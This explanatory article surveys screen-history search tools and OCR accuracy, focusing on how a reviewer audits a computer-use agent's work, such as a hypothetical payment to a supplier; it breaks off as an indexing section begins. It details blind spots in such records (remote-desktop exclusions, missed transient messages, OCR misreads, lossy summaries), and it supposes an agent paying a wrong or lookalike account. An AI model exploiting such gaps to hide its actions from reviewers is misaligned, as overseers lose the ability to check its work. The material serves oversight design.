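# Searching Screen-Recording Histories by On-Screen Text

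## What a searchable screen history is

A screen history is a time-ordered store of images of one computer's screen, kept for later searching. The best-known tool is Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced in May 2024. Someone who half remembers a recipe or an error code types a word, and the software shows the screen as it looked when that word was on it. This works even for things that nobody saved, such as a web page that has since changed or a message in a window that closed an hour ago.

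Most makers of these tools have designed them for the computer's owner, who wants to find something again. More recently, AI systems called computer-use agents have begun to carry out tasks by viewing a screen and operating the mouse and keyboard, opening the same windows and filling in the same forms as a person would. This has added a second kind of user, the reviewer, who checks afterwards what the agent did. Separately from the images, a reviewer may also have an action log, the agent's own record of steps such as clicks and typed strings.

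### From the screen to the search result

The software first captures frames, which are stored images of the screen (Microsoft calls them snapshots). A few hours of work can produce thousands of them. A frame holds only pixels, so the software uses optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the text in the image into searchable characters. Some tools get part of the text from the operating system instead, using the accessibility text that applications supply for screen readers, which are programs that read the screen aloud to blind users.

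The text then goes into a text index, together with the time of the frame it came from, so a search doesn't have to scan every frame. The search can match words, so that "invoice" finds frames containing "invoice", or it can compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text or an image so that similar meanings lie close together. With embeddings, a search for "invoice" may also find "bill". A variant, the screenshot index, skips OCR and stores embeddings of the frames' pixels.

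The last step is going from a search result to the stored frame. Microsoft's *Retrace your steps with Recall* uses the sample query "thin crust pizza". Recall lists text matches and visual matches under separate headings, closest first, and may add related items such as a four cheese pizza or a vegetable flatbread. Selecting a result opens the stored frame, and from there the user can often reopen the web page, presentation or application that was running at the time. People who cannot think of a search word can scroll along a timeline instead.

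### Where the tools came from

Researchers in this field often trace the idea of a searchable personal history to the memex, a device that the engineer Vannevar Bush imagined in 1945 for storing and quickly consulting all of a person's books, records and communications. *Stuff I've Seen* (Dumais, Cutrell and colleagues, 2003), from Microsoft Research, described a practical version for office computers, with a single index over a person's email, web pages, documents and appointments. The software took the text directly from each item in its native format, so it didn't capture screen images or need OCR.

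The study is still useful for what it recorded about how people look for things they have seen before. Over six weeks in 2002, 234 Microsoft employees issued more than 8,200 queries, which averaged 1.59 words. A quarter of them involved a person's name. Users sorted results by date for about 5,000 queries and by relevance for about 2,000. The default setting explains some of that gap, because the preference for date was not statistically reliable among people who started with relevance sorting. Fewer than half of the items people opened dated from the previous month. That is a reason to keep a long history, although the figure comes from mail and files and may not apply to screen images. *Stuff I've Seen* won the 2015 Test of Time award from SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval.

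An index of this kind can find a document, such as an emailed invoice, but has no record of what anyone then did with it.

Two other research projects did record the screen. Around 2000, Li, Spiteri and colleagues described one of them in *Capturing and Indexing Computer-based Activities With Virtual Network Computing*. They built on software that runs applications on one machine and displays them on another. A small program between the two machines timestamped every message, saving screen updates in one log and keystrokes and other events in a separate store, which was an early action log. To find where someone had typed the command "ls", the software looked for an "l" key press followed immediately by an "s", then redrew the screen from that time. Li and colleagues judged keystroke search quicker and less prone to error than OCR. They also noticed that people hardly ever searched by mouse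 click, because they did not remember where they had clicked. Keystroke search cannot find text that a program displayed without anyone typing it.

DejaView, a research prototype for Linux from Columbia University, recorded everything the desktop displayed and indexed all of the text, along with the application and window it came from (Laadan, Baratto and colleagues, 2007). A search produced a gallery of matching screenshots, and the user could revive the whole desktop as it had been at that point and carry on working in it. Laadan and colleagues rejected OCR as too slow and inaccurate for ordinary screen contents, and instead used the text that applications provide to accessibility tools.

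### Rewind, and what became of it

Fifteen years later, in 2022, Dan Siroker and Brett Bejcek announced Rewind, a commercial Mac app that used OCR again. According to 9to5Mac's *‘Rewind AI’ records everything you do on your Mac*, the app combined continuous screen recording with OCR and speech recognition, so that users could type a word or phrase to find when it had appeared or been spoken. In the demonstration described in Cult of Mac's *New Mac app lets you search everything you’ve ever seen or heard*, Siroker searched for "TPS report", found the phrase in the audio of a video call, opened the screen recording of that call, and clicked a web address visible in it to reach the document. The recordings stayed on the user's own machine, and the company claimed to compress them by a factor of up to 3,750 so that they would fit.

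A couple of years later the company renamed itself Limitless and began selling the Pendant, a wearable microphone that recorded and transcribed its owner's conversations. Meta bought the company on 5 December 2025 on undisclosed terms (SiliconANGLE, *Meta acquires Sam Altman-backed AI wearable startup Limitless*, 2025). In *Limitless has been acquired by Meta*, Siroker (2025) told customers that the Pendant would have at least another year of support but Rewind would not. Rewind's final update switched off all screen and audio capture from 19 December 2025.

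So the Mac app no longer records. 9to5Mac's *Rewind Mac app shutting down following Meta’s acquisition of Limitless* (2025) called it useless from that date. The developers of OpenReLife, a free replacement, say Rewind was "remotely blocked" after the sale. Owners had two weeks' notice. Storing the recordings locally did not protect customers from losing the program that made them, which matters to anyone who depends on a screen history as a record of what happened.

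### Recall and the open-source tools

Microsoft presented Recall on 20 May 2024 as a way for people to find things they know they have seen on their PCs. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* compared using it to having a photographic memory and promised a preview on 18 June for a new class of computers with a dedicated AI chip. Microsoft withdrew the preview before that date in a dispute over security. Its developer documentation gives 25 April 2025 as the general release date. Recall saves nothing until the user opts in.

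Independent programmers had started building free versions before the announcement. McGhee's *Remember everything* introduces rem, an open-source Mac program that takes regular screenshots, recognises their text and lets users search it by keyword. Clicking a result opens that point in the timeline. McGhee called recording everything "pretty scary stuff" and published the code so that people could check that nothing leaves their laptop. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, dates rem to 27 December 2023 and shows no changes between the end of May 2024 and the following October.

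OpenRecall followed soon after Microsoft's announcement. TechSpot reported that it offered similar functions on Windows, macOS and Linux without the special chip. It also takes regular screenshots, which users search by typing keywords.

The third of these projects, screenpipe, dates from June 2024 and is the most developed. Like DejaView, it relies mainly on accessibility text, according to its documentation, and falls back on OCR for programs that supply none, such as games and remote desktops. Users can search speech as well as screen text, and can narrow the search by application, window title, web address or date. The project began under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the code. In June 2026 its makers changed the terms to require a paid licence for commercial use, though the code remains public and free for personal use.

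The makers of screenpipe now also pitch it as a memory for AI agents. *screenpipe*, a profile published by the company's investor Y Combinator, argues that agents start each task with only part of the context and could look up the rest in a recording of their user's work. This use differs from a reviewer searching a recording of an agent's work.

Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, reported in October that Microsoft was testing an app that stores only the content a user selects and does not record the screen automatically. That may suit people who dislike Recall, but it would be little use to a reviewer, who needs the frames that nobody thought to save.

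### A payment to find

Suppose a small business gives a computer-use agent a list of office tasks, including paying an invoice of 1,250.00 to a supplier, Oduya Print, whose contact address is accounts@oduyaprint.example. The agent works for several hours while software records its screen. Afterwards, a reviewer wants to see the frame in which the agent was about to send the money, with the recipient and the amount on display.

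The reviewer is in some ways better off than the owner of an ordinary PC. The employees in Dumais and colleagues' study typed a word or two and relied on a rough memory of when and with whom. The reviewer has no memory of the session but can search for an exact amount, name or address. Matching by meaning is less useful here than in the pizza example, because 1,520.00 resembles 1,250.00 but is the wrong amount.

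The text a reviewer searches for will be on the screen many times. The amount probably appears in the email that brought the invoice, in the invoice itself, in the payment form, on the confirmation page and perhaps in a list of transactions an hour later. A search returns every frame that displayed 1,250.00, but the reviewer wants the one in which the agent acted on it. An action log can help, because it gives the time of a click on the "pay" button, and the frames around that time show what the button applied to. The log may contain little detail here, though, since an agent that picks Oduya Print from a list of saved payees never types the name.

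A search that finds nothing also affects the two users differently. The owner wastes a few minutes. To the reviewer, the empty result looks like a finding, but it could mean that the agent never paid, that the software captured no frame at that moment, or that the OCR misread a digit.

Reviewers worry most that the agent paid the wrong party. If it sent the 1,250.00 to another account, a search for "Oduya Print" may find the email and the invoice, both in order, but miss the payment form because the name was not on it. The reviewer would have to search for the amount separately and read the recipient off the frame.

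## Capturing the screen: how often, and what is left out

A reviewer can read the recipient off a payment form only if the software saved a frame while the form was open. That depends on when the software saves frames, how much of the screen it includes, how it stores the images and when it deletes them, all of which designers and users choose before any OCR starts. The table gives these settings for four tools. The entries for Recall, rem and screenpipe come from their makers. For Rewind, which no longer records, the capture interval comes from Numeric Citizen's *Rewinding 30 Days of My Experience with Rewind for Mac*, a 2023 user account, and the retention options come from The Sweet Setup's review, *A First Look at Rewind.ai*.

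| Tool | When it saves a frame | Form of storage | How long frames last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewind | Every 2 seconds | Compressed video | One week to forever, as the user chose |
| Recall | "Periodically", while the screen differs from the previous frame (every 5 seconds in 2024) | Separate images | Until the disk allowance fills, or 30 to 180 days |
| rem | Every 2 seconds | Video, plus a database | Until the user deletes everything |
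| screenpipe | On events such as a click, with a 5-second fallback | Separate JPEG images | Until an age limit that the user sets |

### Timers and events

If text appears at a random point in a capture timer's cycle, the chance that at least one frame shows it is *d*/*T*, where *d* is how long the text stays on screen and *T* is the capture interval. Once *d* reaches *T*, capture is certain. A message shown for two seconds has a 2/5 chance of being captured at a five-second interval. Rewind and rem, which capture every two seconds, would always catch that message, but would catch a one-second message only half the time. Repeated appearances raise the chance, so text shown for two seconds on three unrelated occasions has a chance of 1 − (3/5)³, or about 78%, of reaching at least one frame at the five-second interval.

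In 2024, Microsoft's *Manage Recall* gave the capture interval as five seconds. Microsoft has since replaced the number with "periodically", so the 2/5 may no longer hold for Recall.

Screenpipe has moved away from timers. One page of its documentation describes what appears to be the older design, which captured one frame a second by default, or one every two seconds on a Mac. Its makers say the current design captures the screen when the operating system reports an event: a switch to another application or tab, a mouse click, a copy to the clipboard, the end of a scroll, or a half-second pause in typing. If none of these happens, it captures every five seconds anyway, to catch things like notifications that appear on their own. The makers say the delay between event and capture is under half a second.

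This works well for the immediate result of an action and less well for anything that arrives late. Suppose someone clicks "pay" and the software saves a frame half a second later. The bank's message appears one second after the click and vanishes two seconds later. If nothing else happens before the five-second fallback, no frame shows the message. Similarly, the typing rule saves no frame of a wrong amount if the person corrects it without pausing. However, screenpipe also keeps keystrokes in a separate table, where a reviewer might find the mistake.

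Recall keeps a frame only when the screen differs from the last one. This saves a lot of space, since most of a desktop stays the same from one moment to the next, but it can make the history harder to interpret. If the comparison ignores small differences, it could discard the frame in which 1,520.00 became 1,250.00. A ten-minute gap in the timeline may mean that nothing changed or that someone had paused the recording. It helps a little that screenpipe stores the event that triggered each frame, because a run of frames marked "idle" shows that the software was still working.

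A search can also cover less of the screen than the frame shows. screenpipe captures the whole monitor but takes accessibility text only from the window in focus. If the invoice is open beside the payment form, the frame shows both, but the index holds the text of only one. When an application supplies no accessibility text, OCR reads the entire image, so how much of the same layout is searchable can depend on the application. Recall's frames include everything except the taskbar. On company computers, administrators can connect software that removes individual windows containing restricted data and leaves the rest of the frame.

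### Disk space

In *Windows Recall demands an extraordinary level of trust that Microsoft hasn’t earned* (2024), Cunningham tested a preview of Recall and found that each image from a 2560×1440 screen took 500 to 600 KB. Capturing the screen every five seconds for eight hours produces 5,760 frames, or about 3.5 GB at 600 KB each, before the software removes duplicates. By default, Recall may use 25 GB on a computer with a 256 GB drive, 75 GB with 512 GB, and 150 GB with a terabyte or more. At 3.5 GB a day, the smallest allowance would fill in a week and the largest in about six weeks of daily use.

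Yet Microsoft estimated at launch that 25 GB holds about three months of frames, Quartz reported. Over 65 working days, that is 385 MB a day, or about 640 images of the size Cunningham measured. If both figures are right, Recall saves only about one frame for every nine ticks of the timer. Duplicate removal could plausibly reduce the number of frames that much when someone is mostly reading. Microsoft may also have assumed smaller images or shorter days.

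The text takes almost no space compared with the images. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who examined the same preview, reported in *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* that several days of use produced a database of around 90 KB, less than a fifth the size of a single image. As plain text, 90 KB would fill only a few dozen screens, so the database must have been heavily compressed or the use must have been light. Even if the true figure were a hundred times larger, a tool could keep the text for years after deleting the images. A reviewer would then have search results with no picture to check them against.

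Video compression is the usual way to shrink the images. A video file stores mainly the differences between one frame and the next, and on a desktop these are often slight. Rewind's advertised factor of 3,750 would shrink a 10.5 GB recording to 2.8 MB, the example that 9to5Mac reported. Users reported less dramatic results:

- The Sweet Setup's reviewer used 24 GB in two months, against the company's own prediction of about 14 GB a month.
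- Numeric Citizen used 6 GB in a month, with audio recording off and screen recording often off during YouTube videos.
- The author of Fresh van Root's *Early Review of Rewind* used about 2.5 GB in roughly two weeks.

An uncompressed 2560×1440 image takes about 11 MB at three bytes per pixel, so capturing one every two seconds for eight hours a day produces roughly 159 GB a day, or 4.8 TB over thirty days. The advertised compression factor of 3,750 would reduce that to 1.3 GB a month. The users' figures work out at 5 to 12 GB a month, four to nine times as much. Their screens and working hours varied, and some of the space went on audio, but the advertised factor probably describes a recording in which very little moved. Ordinary results were still impressive. On the same assumptions, Numeric Citizen's 6 GB a month comes to about 14 KB per frame.

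screenpipe used to store video too and now writes a JPEG file for each frame. Its makers estimate about 80 KB per image at 1080p and 3,840 frames in eight hours, for a total of about 300 MB. They compare this with 28,800 frames and 0.8 to 1.6 GB for a recorder that captures once a second. Their frame count averages one every 7.5 seconds, which is fewer than the five-second fallback would produce by itself, so it must assume that the software discards captures of an unchanged screen.

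For a reviewer, the quality of the stored image matters more than the storage saved. Numeric Citizen found Rewind's images surprisingly good, but fuzzy when things moved fast. A reviewer may be able to recognise a web page in a blurred frame but not tell a 3 from an 8 in an account number. If the software ran OCR before compressing the image, the index could contain a digit that nobody can check against the stored image.

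When Recall reaches its storage allowance, it deletes the oldest frames first. When the drive has less than 25 GB free, Recall stops saving frames, so the newest part of the history is lost. Capturing an agent around the clock, with one frame every five seconds, would produce 17,280 frames a day, or 10.4 GB at 600 KB each. Without duplicate removal, this would fill the 25 GB allowance in less than two and a half days. rem's makers offered only a button to delete all data and listed finer control as a planned feature.

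### Gaps in the record

The makers of these tools exclude some things from the archive. Recall skips private windows in Edge, Firefox, Chrome and other common browsers, and Rewind paused recording whenever the user opened one. Recall also leaves out game video when Windows is in Game Mode, and anything protected by digital rights management, the copy protection that film and music services use. Its filter for sensitive information discards frames in which it detects details such as card numbers.

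Users can add their own exclusions. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* explains how to filter out applications and websites, and warns that the website filter covers only the tab in the foreground. Parts of a filtered site can still appear in a frame as embedded content, in the browser's history or as the label of another open tab, so a search may find a trace of a site whose pages are missing. Users can also pause the recording, as Numeric Citizen often did for YouTube, or delete frames later. Microsoft's *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space* lists options to delete frames from the past hour, day, week or month, or every frame from one application or site.

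The developers of other programs can create gaps without asking the user. The privacy-focused browser Brave has Windows treat all its windows as private, so Recall saves none of them by default. The messaging app Signal blocks Recall with a Windows copyright-protection feature (Schneier, 2025, *Signal Blocks Windows Recall*). Someone searching for a Signal conversation will find nothing, even with the most permissive Recall settings.

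Remote sessions are the exclusion most likely to surprise a reviewer of agents. Recall doesn't save what appears in Microsoft's Remote Desktop Connection, its virtual machine viewer or its Azure Virtual Desktop client. Developers often run agents inside a virtual machine to isolate them from the rest of the computer. If the reviewer ran Recall on the outer machine and watched the agent through one of these programs, the archive would contain none of the agent's work. To capture that work, the recorder has to run inside the machine the agent uses.

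Whatever the capture settings, a frame contains only what the screen displayed. If an invoice's total is at the bottom of a page and nobody scrolls down to it, no frame will include it. Text covered by another window is also missing.

For these reasons, a search with no result does not show that something never appeared. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain warning appeared, and that it would have stayed up for two seconds. Under a five-second timer, with perfect OCR and no other gaps, an empty search lowers that probability to 37.5%. (In ten such cases, the warning appears in five on average, and the timer misses three of those. The search is therefore empty in eight cases, and the warning appeared in three of them.) If the warning would have stayed up for five seconds or more, the same empty search would show that it did not appear. In practice, a reviewer should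 look at the timeline around the relevant time before trusting an empty result. The result is far more informative if the timeline has frames every few seconds with the right application in view than if it has a gap of several minutes.

### One frame for each action

A computer-use agent works one step at a time, so saving a frame after each action works better than saving frames on a timer. If the agent acts every two seconds, a five-second timer captures only about two in five screen states. If it acts every twenty seconds, the same timer saves each unchanged screen four times. Saving one frame per action gives one image for each decision at either speed. At 600 KB per frame, a thousand actions take 600 MB.

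A recorder that captures the screen when the user acts should save the frame just before the action. When someone clicks "pay", that frame shows the recipient and the amount, whereas a frame taken afterwards shows the confirmation page. Even a recorder that saves both frames misses a message that appears and disappears between two actions, so capturing a frame at long, regular intervals is still worthwhile.

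Storing every frame takes few resources. Running a model on every frame takes far more, which is a problem particularly on the user's own computer. *FOCAL* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, April 2026) tests a way to reduce that computation in a system that turns a stretch of desktop work into a written summary organised by task. The system has to choose which frames to analyse, as a screen history might, though it isn't a search tool.

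For each action, FOCAL captures a screenshot, the application name and the window title. A language model reads only the names and titles from the whole session, assigns each action to a task and picks the screenshots worth examining. A vision model then describes only those screenshots. The system keeps the descriptions for each task in a separate store, so that notes on a video the user watched during a break don't get mixed into the account of a slide deck. It writes the summary from these stores.

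Yin and colleagues built 420 test sessions from 2,572 screenshots and compared FOCAL with a simple system that sent every screenshot to the vision model. In the 320 sessions with several tasks, FOCAL averaged 4.8 calls to the vision model per session instead of 17.3 and used 60.4% fewer tokens, the units of text and image data that a model processes. It also scored 0.61 on keeping key information, while the simple system scored 0.38. The score is *c*/(*c* + 2*w* + *m*), where *c* is the number of key points the summary placed under the right task, *w* is the number it placed under a wrong task, and *m* is the number it missed.

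The improvement came from the stored notes, not from looking at fewer frames. When Yin and colleagues tested frame selection without any notes, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.36, which they attributed to evidence lost with the skipped frames. Adding separate notes for each task raised it to 0.61. A version that examined every frame and kept all its notes in one shared store scored slightly higher, at 0.66, but it used more than two and a half times as many tokens, and a model acting as judge rated its summaries lower overall. These results all come from one laptop and one small language model, on sessions assembled mostly from video editing, image editing and slide-making.

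A reviewer has reason to be wary of this kind of selection because the model that picks the frames receives only application names and window titles. A browser tab headed "New payment" has the same title whether the form holds 1,250.00 or 1,520.00. A recorder for agents could use FOCAL's method to decide which frames an expensive model describes, while still saving the frame for every action and running ordinary OCR on all of them.

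## Turning pixels into text, and how often it goes wrong

A frame of the payment form shows the recipient and the amount, but a search for "1,250.00" will find it only if the index contains those eight characters. When the indexed text comes from OCR, one wrong character can make a search for an exact amount or address miss the frame.

### How OCR reads a screen

OCR software generally finds the areas of an image that contain text, turns each line into characters, puts the lines in reading order, and outputs the characters with their positions in the image.

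In *Text Extraction and Retrieval from Smartphone Screenshots*, Chiatti, Cho and colleagues (2018) built a system of this kind for researchers who study how people use their phones. The software converted each screenshot to greyscale and then to pure black and white, using one brightness threshold for the whole image. It thickened the white areas, which now included the text, until neighbouring letters merged, and drew a rectangle around each merged area. Then it ran Tesseract, a free OCR program, on the rectangles from top to bottom and left to right.

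Tesseract 3 first tries to recognise each word separately, then uses the words it recognised well as samples of the page's lettering to help it recognise the rest. Version 4 adds a neural network that processes a whole line at once. Context helps with ordinary words, since "invoice" is far more likely than "lnvoice", but not much with amounts, because any digit can follow any other.

Reading order matters when someone searches for a phrase. A payment form often has labels in the left column and values in the right. Software that reads across the rows produces "Amount 1,250.00". Software that reads down the columns produces "Recipient Amount Oduya Print 1,250.00", which separates the label from its value, so a search for the phrase "Amount 1,250.00" fails. A search for "1,250.00" alone works either way.

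The positions of the recognized words let a search tool highlight a match in the frame. They also show which window displayed "1,250.00" when an invoice and a payment form are open side by side.

### What makes screens hard

Chiatti and colleagues put OCR accuracy on scanned documents above 99%. Screen text is in some ways easier to read than a scan because it is level and evenly lit, but its letters have far fewer pixels. Nine-point type is 12 pixels tall on a standard 96-dpi monitor and about 37 pixels tall in a 300-dpi scan, so a letter on the monitor has roughly a tenth as many pixels. High-resolution displays make up much of the difference. Compression blurs the edges that distinguish an "e" from a "c", so it is better to run OCR before compressing the image.

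Low contrast can also cause text to be missed. Many forms grey out fields that the user cannot edit, and one of these may hold a saved payee's name. In a system like Chiatti and colleagues', if the letters and background are too close in brightness, both fall on the same side of the threshold and the text disappears before recognition starts.

OCR can also misread icons as stray letters when they sit in line with text. This happened so often in the status bar at the top of the phone screen that Chiatti and colleagues wrote a rule to delete that line from the output.

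Chiatti and colleagues expected laptop screenshots to be harder to read than phone screenshots because a laptop can show several windows at once. If a white browser window is open beside a dark text editor, a threshold that turns the browser's dark letters white also turns the editor's dark background white, and the thickening step then covers the editor's letters. They proposed isolating the main active window first, but that would leave the text of every other window out of the index. Newer programs find text with neural networks and don't depend on a single threshold, but when a window covers half a line, they can still read only the visible part.

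Some characters look nearly the same at any size, such as the digit 0 and a capital O, the digit 1 and a lower-case l, or 5 and S. In "1,250.00", five of the eight characters belong to one of these pairs.

### How often OCR gets it wrong

Researchers usually measure OCR by its character error rate, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the true text, divided by the number of characters in the true text. If OCR reads "1,250.00" as "l,25O.00", two substitutions would correct it, so the rate is 2/8, or 25%. The rate doesn't always reflect whether a search will find the text. If OCR outputs the correct amount twice with a space between, correcting it takes nine deletions and the rate is 9/8, or 112.5%, but a search would still find the amount.

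Chiatti and colleagues collected more than a million screenshots, one every five seconds, from the phones and laptops of 54 people. Three annotators transcribed 1,360 of the phone screenshots by hand. On these, Tesseract 4 had a character error rate of 25.2%, against 27.4% for version 3. Tesseract 4's rate was 31.2% before the researchers corrected mistakes in the transcriptions, so those corrections lowered the measured error more than the software upgrade did. The error rates also include differences in capitals and punctuation, which many searches ignore.

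That test used an early release of Tesseract 4, so it is a poor guide to current software, but it still helps show how errors are spread. The word error rate, which is the same calculation with words in place of characters, was 33.9%, so at least 66% of the words came out right. If a quarter of the characters had gone wrong at random, a five-letter word would have come out right only 24% of the time. The errors must have clustered, with some parts of the screen badly garbled or duplicated and others nearly clean. Some of the word errors came from reading order, since the rate fell to 28.8% when Chiatti and colleagues ignored the order of the words.

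Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MobileDreamer*, checked a much newer program, PaddleOCR-VL, a small AI model that takes an image of a document and writes out its contents. They used it to turn each phone screenshot into a list of elements with their text and positions, which they needed to train a model that predicts what a phone will display after an AI agent's next action. Three annotators compared the output with 300 randomly chosen screenshots. Of the elements that PaddleOCR-VL returned, 96.8% were correct, and it correctly returned 88.7% of the elements it should have.

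The annotators also counted how many screenshots had at least one error of each kind:

- 23.4% had a missing element.
- 12.5% had misread text.
- 5.2% had an element that was not on the screen at all.

These errors clustered too. About 11% of all elements were lost, but fewer than a quarter of the screenshots had any missing. If the screenshots held similar numbers of elements, an affected one lost nearly half of its own. (The share would be nearer a third if the 11% also includes misread elements.)

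Missing elements do the most harm to a reviewer because the index has nothing to match. The reviewer may still find a misread amount by searching for the words around it, and can dismiss a false result from an invented amount by opening the frame.

A third set of figures comes from *Self-Conditioned Positional HNSW for Overlap-Aware Retrieval in Chunked-Document RAG Systems* (Sundar and Morabia, 2026), which reports an audit at eBay of text that OCR had extracted as evidence for disputes between buyers and sellers. Five analysts rated 70 cases. A case passed if it scored at least 4 for overall OCR quality and at least 3 for usefulness as evidence.

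| Type of image | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Clean chat screenshots | 95% |
| Email and page captures | 85% |
| Mixed-interface screenshots | 78% |
| Photos of labels and receipts | 60% |
| Handwritten or blurry captures | 45% |

Screenshots could pass with errors in their text. All five analysts passed one chat screenshot whose text included bits of the surrounding interface. The percentages are also shaky. The 70 cases covered five types, or only about 14 each if spread evenly, and the median case averaged 3.2 for OCR quality, well below the pass mark. That score is hard to reconcile with these pass rates unless poor images made up much of the sample. The ranking is more believable, and it puts mixed interfaces, the type most like a working desktop, well behind clean chats.

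Chiatti's and Cao's measurements both come from phones, which usually show one application at a time in fairly large type. The same OCR software probably does somewhat worse on a crowded desktop.

### What errors do to an exact search

Searches by topic still work despite many of these errors, and switching OCR engines barely changes their results. But a reviewer looking for one amount or address needs every character to be correct. If OCR gets each character wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, it reads a string of *n* characters correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the payment to Oduya Print.

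| Search string | Characters | 1% error rate | 2% error rate | 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 5 | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 1,250.00 | 8 | 92% | 85% | 66% |
| oduyaprint | 10 | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| accounts@oduyaprint.example | 27 | 76% | 58% | 25% |

Cao and colleagues' result suggests that the 1% and 2% columns are about right for recent software on phone screens, since an error rate of 1.5% per character would give roughly their 88.7% for an eight-character string.

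The formula overstates the losses when errors cluster. Suppose that nine-tenths of the text on a screen is read perfectly and the other tenth has an error rate of 10%. The average is still 1%, but the address is read correctly 91% of the time instead of 76%. For a payment, though, there are reasons to expect more errors than average. Amounts consist largely of look-alike characters, with no context to correct them. The string the reviewer needs may also be in the bad tenth of the screen, for example in a greyed-out field, where the address would be read correctly only 6% of the time.

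The same text usually appears in several frames, but identical frames usually don't help OCR correct a mistake. At a 2% error rate, three independent readings of the address would include at least one correct reading 93% of the time. But if a payment form stays open for three frames, OCR processes the same pixels each time and will normally make the same mistake. A tool that discards duplicate frames reads the form only once.

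Readings of text that appears in different places are closer to independent, because the typeface, size and background change. The address, like the amount, might appear in five places, from the invoice email to the list of transactions. At a 1% error rate, a search would almost certainly find at least one of the five. It would find all five only 26% of the time, and the chance of finding the payment form in particular would still be 76%. A reviewer who saw four results couldn't tell from the list that a fifth was missing. Even these readings aren't fully independent, since an l looks like a 1 in many typefaces.

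A reviewer can improve the odds by searching for part of the string, such as "oduyaprint", if the index allows it. Whether it does depends on how the index splits text, and amounts with commas and decimal points are a particular problem. At a 2% error rate, accepting matches with one wrong character also raises the chance of finding the address from 58% to 90%. Near matching works less well for amounts, because more than fifty other amounts differ from 1,250.00 by a single digit. A search that accepts 1,260.00 and 1,950.00 will also return invoices unrelated to Oduya Print.

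### Text that needs no OCR

Accessibility text avoids recognition errors because the characters come straight from the application. The computer stores 0 and O as different codes, so it doesn't matter how alike they look.

Accessibility text could help a reviewer who suspects fraud. Suppose the agent sent the money to a payee with the address accounts@oduyaprlnt.example, where an l has replaced the i in "print". OCR may well output the genuine address, particularly if its model favours familiar spellings, and a search for that address would then return the fraudulent payment. A reviewer who glanced at the frame could easily make the same mistake. Accessibility text would preserve the l, so an exact search for the genuine address would leave out the payment form. A reviewer who expected to see the form in the results would then have a reason to look closer.

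Accessibility text is limited because it depends on what the application's developers supply. A scanned invoice is a picture, so its total reaches the operating system as text only if someone has already run OCR on the document. Web developers can also give screen readers a label that differs from the visible text, and applications sometimes include text that the user would have to scroll to see. A match in accessibility text therefore does not prove that the words were visible, and an agent that works only from images may never have received them.

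A recorder that kept both accessibility text and OCR text for every frame could flag where they disagree. With the false address, a disagreement over one letter would be a strong clue to the error. Screenpipe runs OCR only as a fallback, which saves computing but prevents this comparison.

### From Chronicle to Computer History

OpenAI tried both approaches within a few months. In April 2026 it released Chronicle, an optional preview for Mac users of its coding agent, Codex. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex* described it as a tool for developers and professionals, not for PC users in general. Chronicle was meant to let Codex infer, for example, which error message someone was asking about, so that people didn't have to explain their work each time.

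OpenAI's *Chronicle* documentation describes a feature that took screenshots on the user's Mac and occasionally started a temporary Codex session. The session could use selected frames, their OCR text, times and file paths to write short summaries called memories. OpenAI warned that this quickly used up a subscriber's allowance.

In mid-August 2026 OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History, part of the ChatGPT app for Mac. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*, reported that OpenAI had rebuilt the system, not just renamed it. The new version takes no screenshots and does not need permission to record the screen. It records accessibility text and interaction events such as clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between applications. OpenAI said it uses fewer tokens than Chronicle and gives users more privacy controls. *Dear diary*, a blog post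 by the security company Kaspersky, suggested that OpenAI had also watched the public reaction to Recall and wanted to avoid constant screenshots.

| | Chronicle | Computer History |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | Screenshots, with text from OCR | Interaction events and accessibility text |
| Time that raw data stays on the Mac | 6 hours | Up to 48 hours |
| What remains afterwards | Unencrypted text files of memories | Unencrypted text files of memories |
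| Where a model writes the memories | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI's servers |

Chronicle's six-hour limit applied only while the software was running, because that was when it deleted old screenshots. For both products, OpenAI said that it did not keep the raw data on its servers after processing unless the law required it. The memory files stay on the Mac until the user deletes them. Other programs may be able to read them, and Kaspersky pointed out that data-stealing malware could take them.

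Computer History is off by default. OpenAI initially excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, then made it available to Pro subscribers there on 20 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Users can exclude applications and websites. They can also clear the last ten minutes, hour or day of history, or all of it, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*.

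An event can contain details that OCR would struggle to recover. Kaspersky lists window titles, blocks of text, text typed into fields and the names of clicked interface elements. If an agent chose Oduya Print from a list of saved payees and the software recorded the click, the event could include the payee's exact name even though nobody typed it.

Events leave out whatever the application does not describe in words. Kaspersky notes that Computer History gets a photo's file name but not the picture, and a video's title and description but not the video. For a scanned invoice, the events might contain only the file name. Events also omit the screen layout, so a reviewer could not tell whether a warning was visible beside the button or hidden behind another window.

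The record contains much less detail once the model has summarised it. Kaspersky cites tests by forensic researchers in which two hours of ordinary use generated about 3,500 events, or roughly 290 every ten minutes. In MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History*, the software wrote one summary for each ten minutes of work, and the summary the reviewer examined was just under 700 words. At the rate Kaspersky cites, that is a little over two words per event.

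The summary that MacStories printed kept to what the events could establish. The MacStories reviewer had queued a screenshot for upload to the site's image store. The summary recorded the screenshot's name and its place in the queue, and added that "no completed upload or copied Markdown image link was observed". A similar entry about a payment would show that the agent had filled in the form, but that there was no record of the bank accepting the payment.

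However, the model that writes a summary may leave out details, for example by writing "paid a supplier invoice" without the amount. For up to 48 hours, the reviewer could search the event files for "1,250.00" if they had access to them. After that, a search covers only the summaries, and there are no frames to check them against.

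## Building the index and searching it for an exact value

A screen history needs an index whether its text comes from OCR or from the operating system. When someone searches for a word, the index has to lead to the frame that displayed it, along with the time, the application and ideally its position on the screen. Outsiders have documented how Rewind and the 2024 preview of Recall did this. Both kept their text in SQLite, a free database program built into many desktop and phone applications.

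### Rewind's path from a word to a highlight

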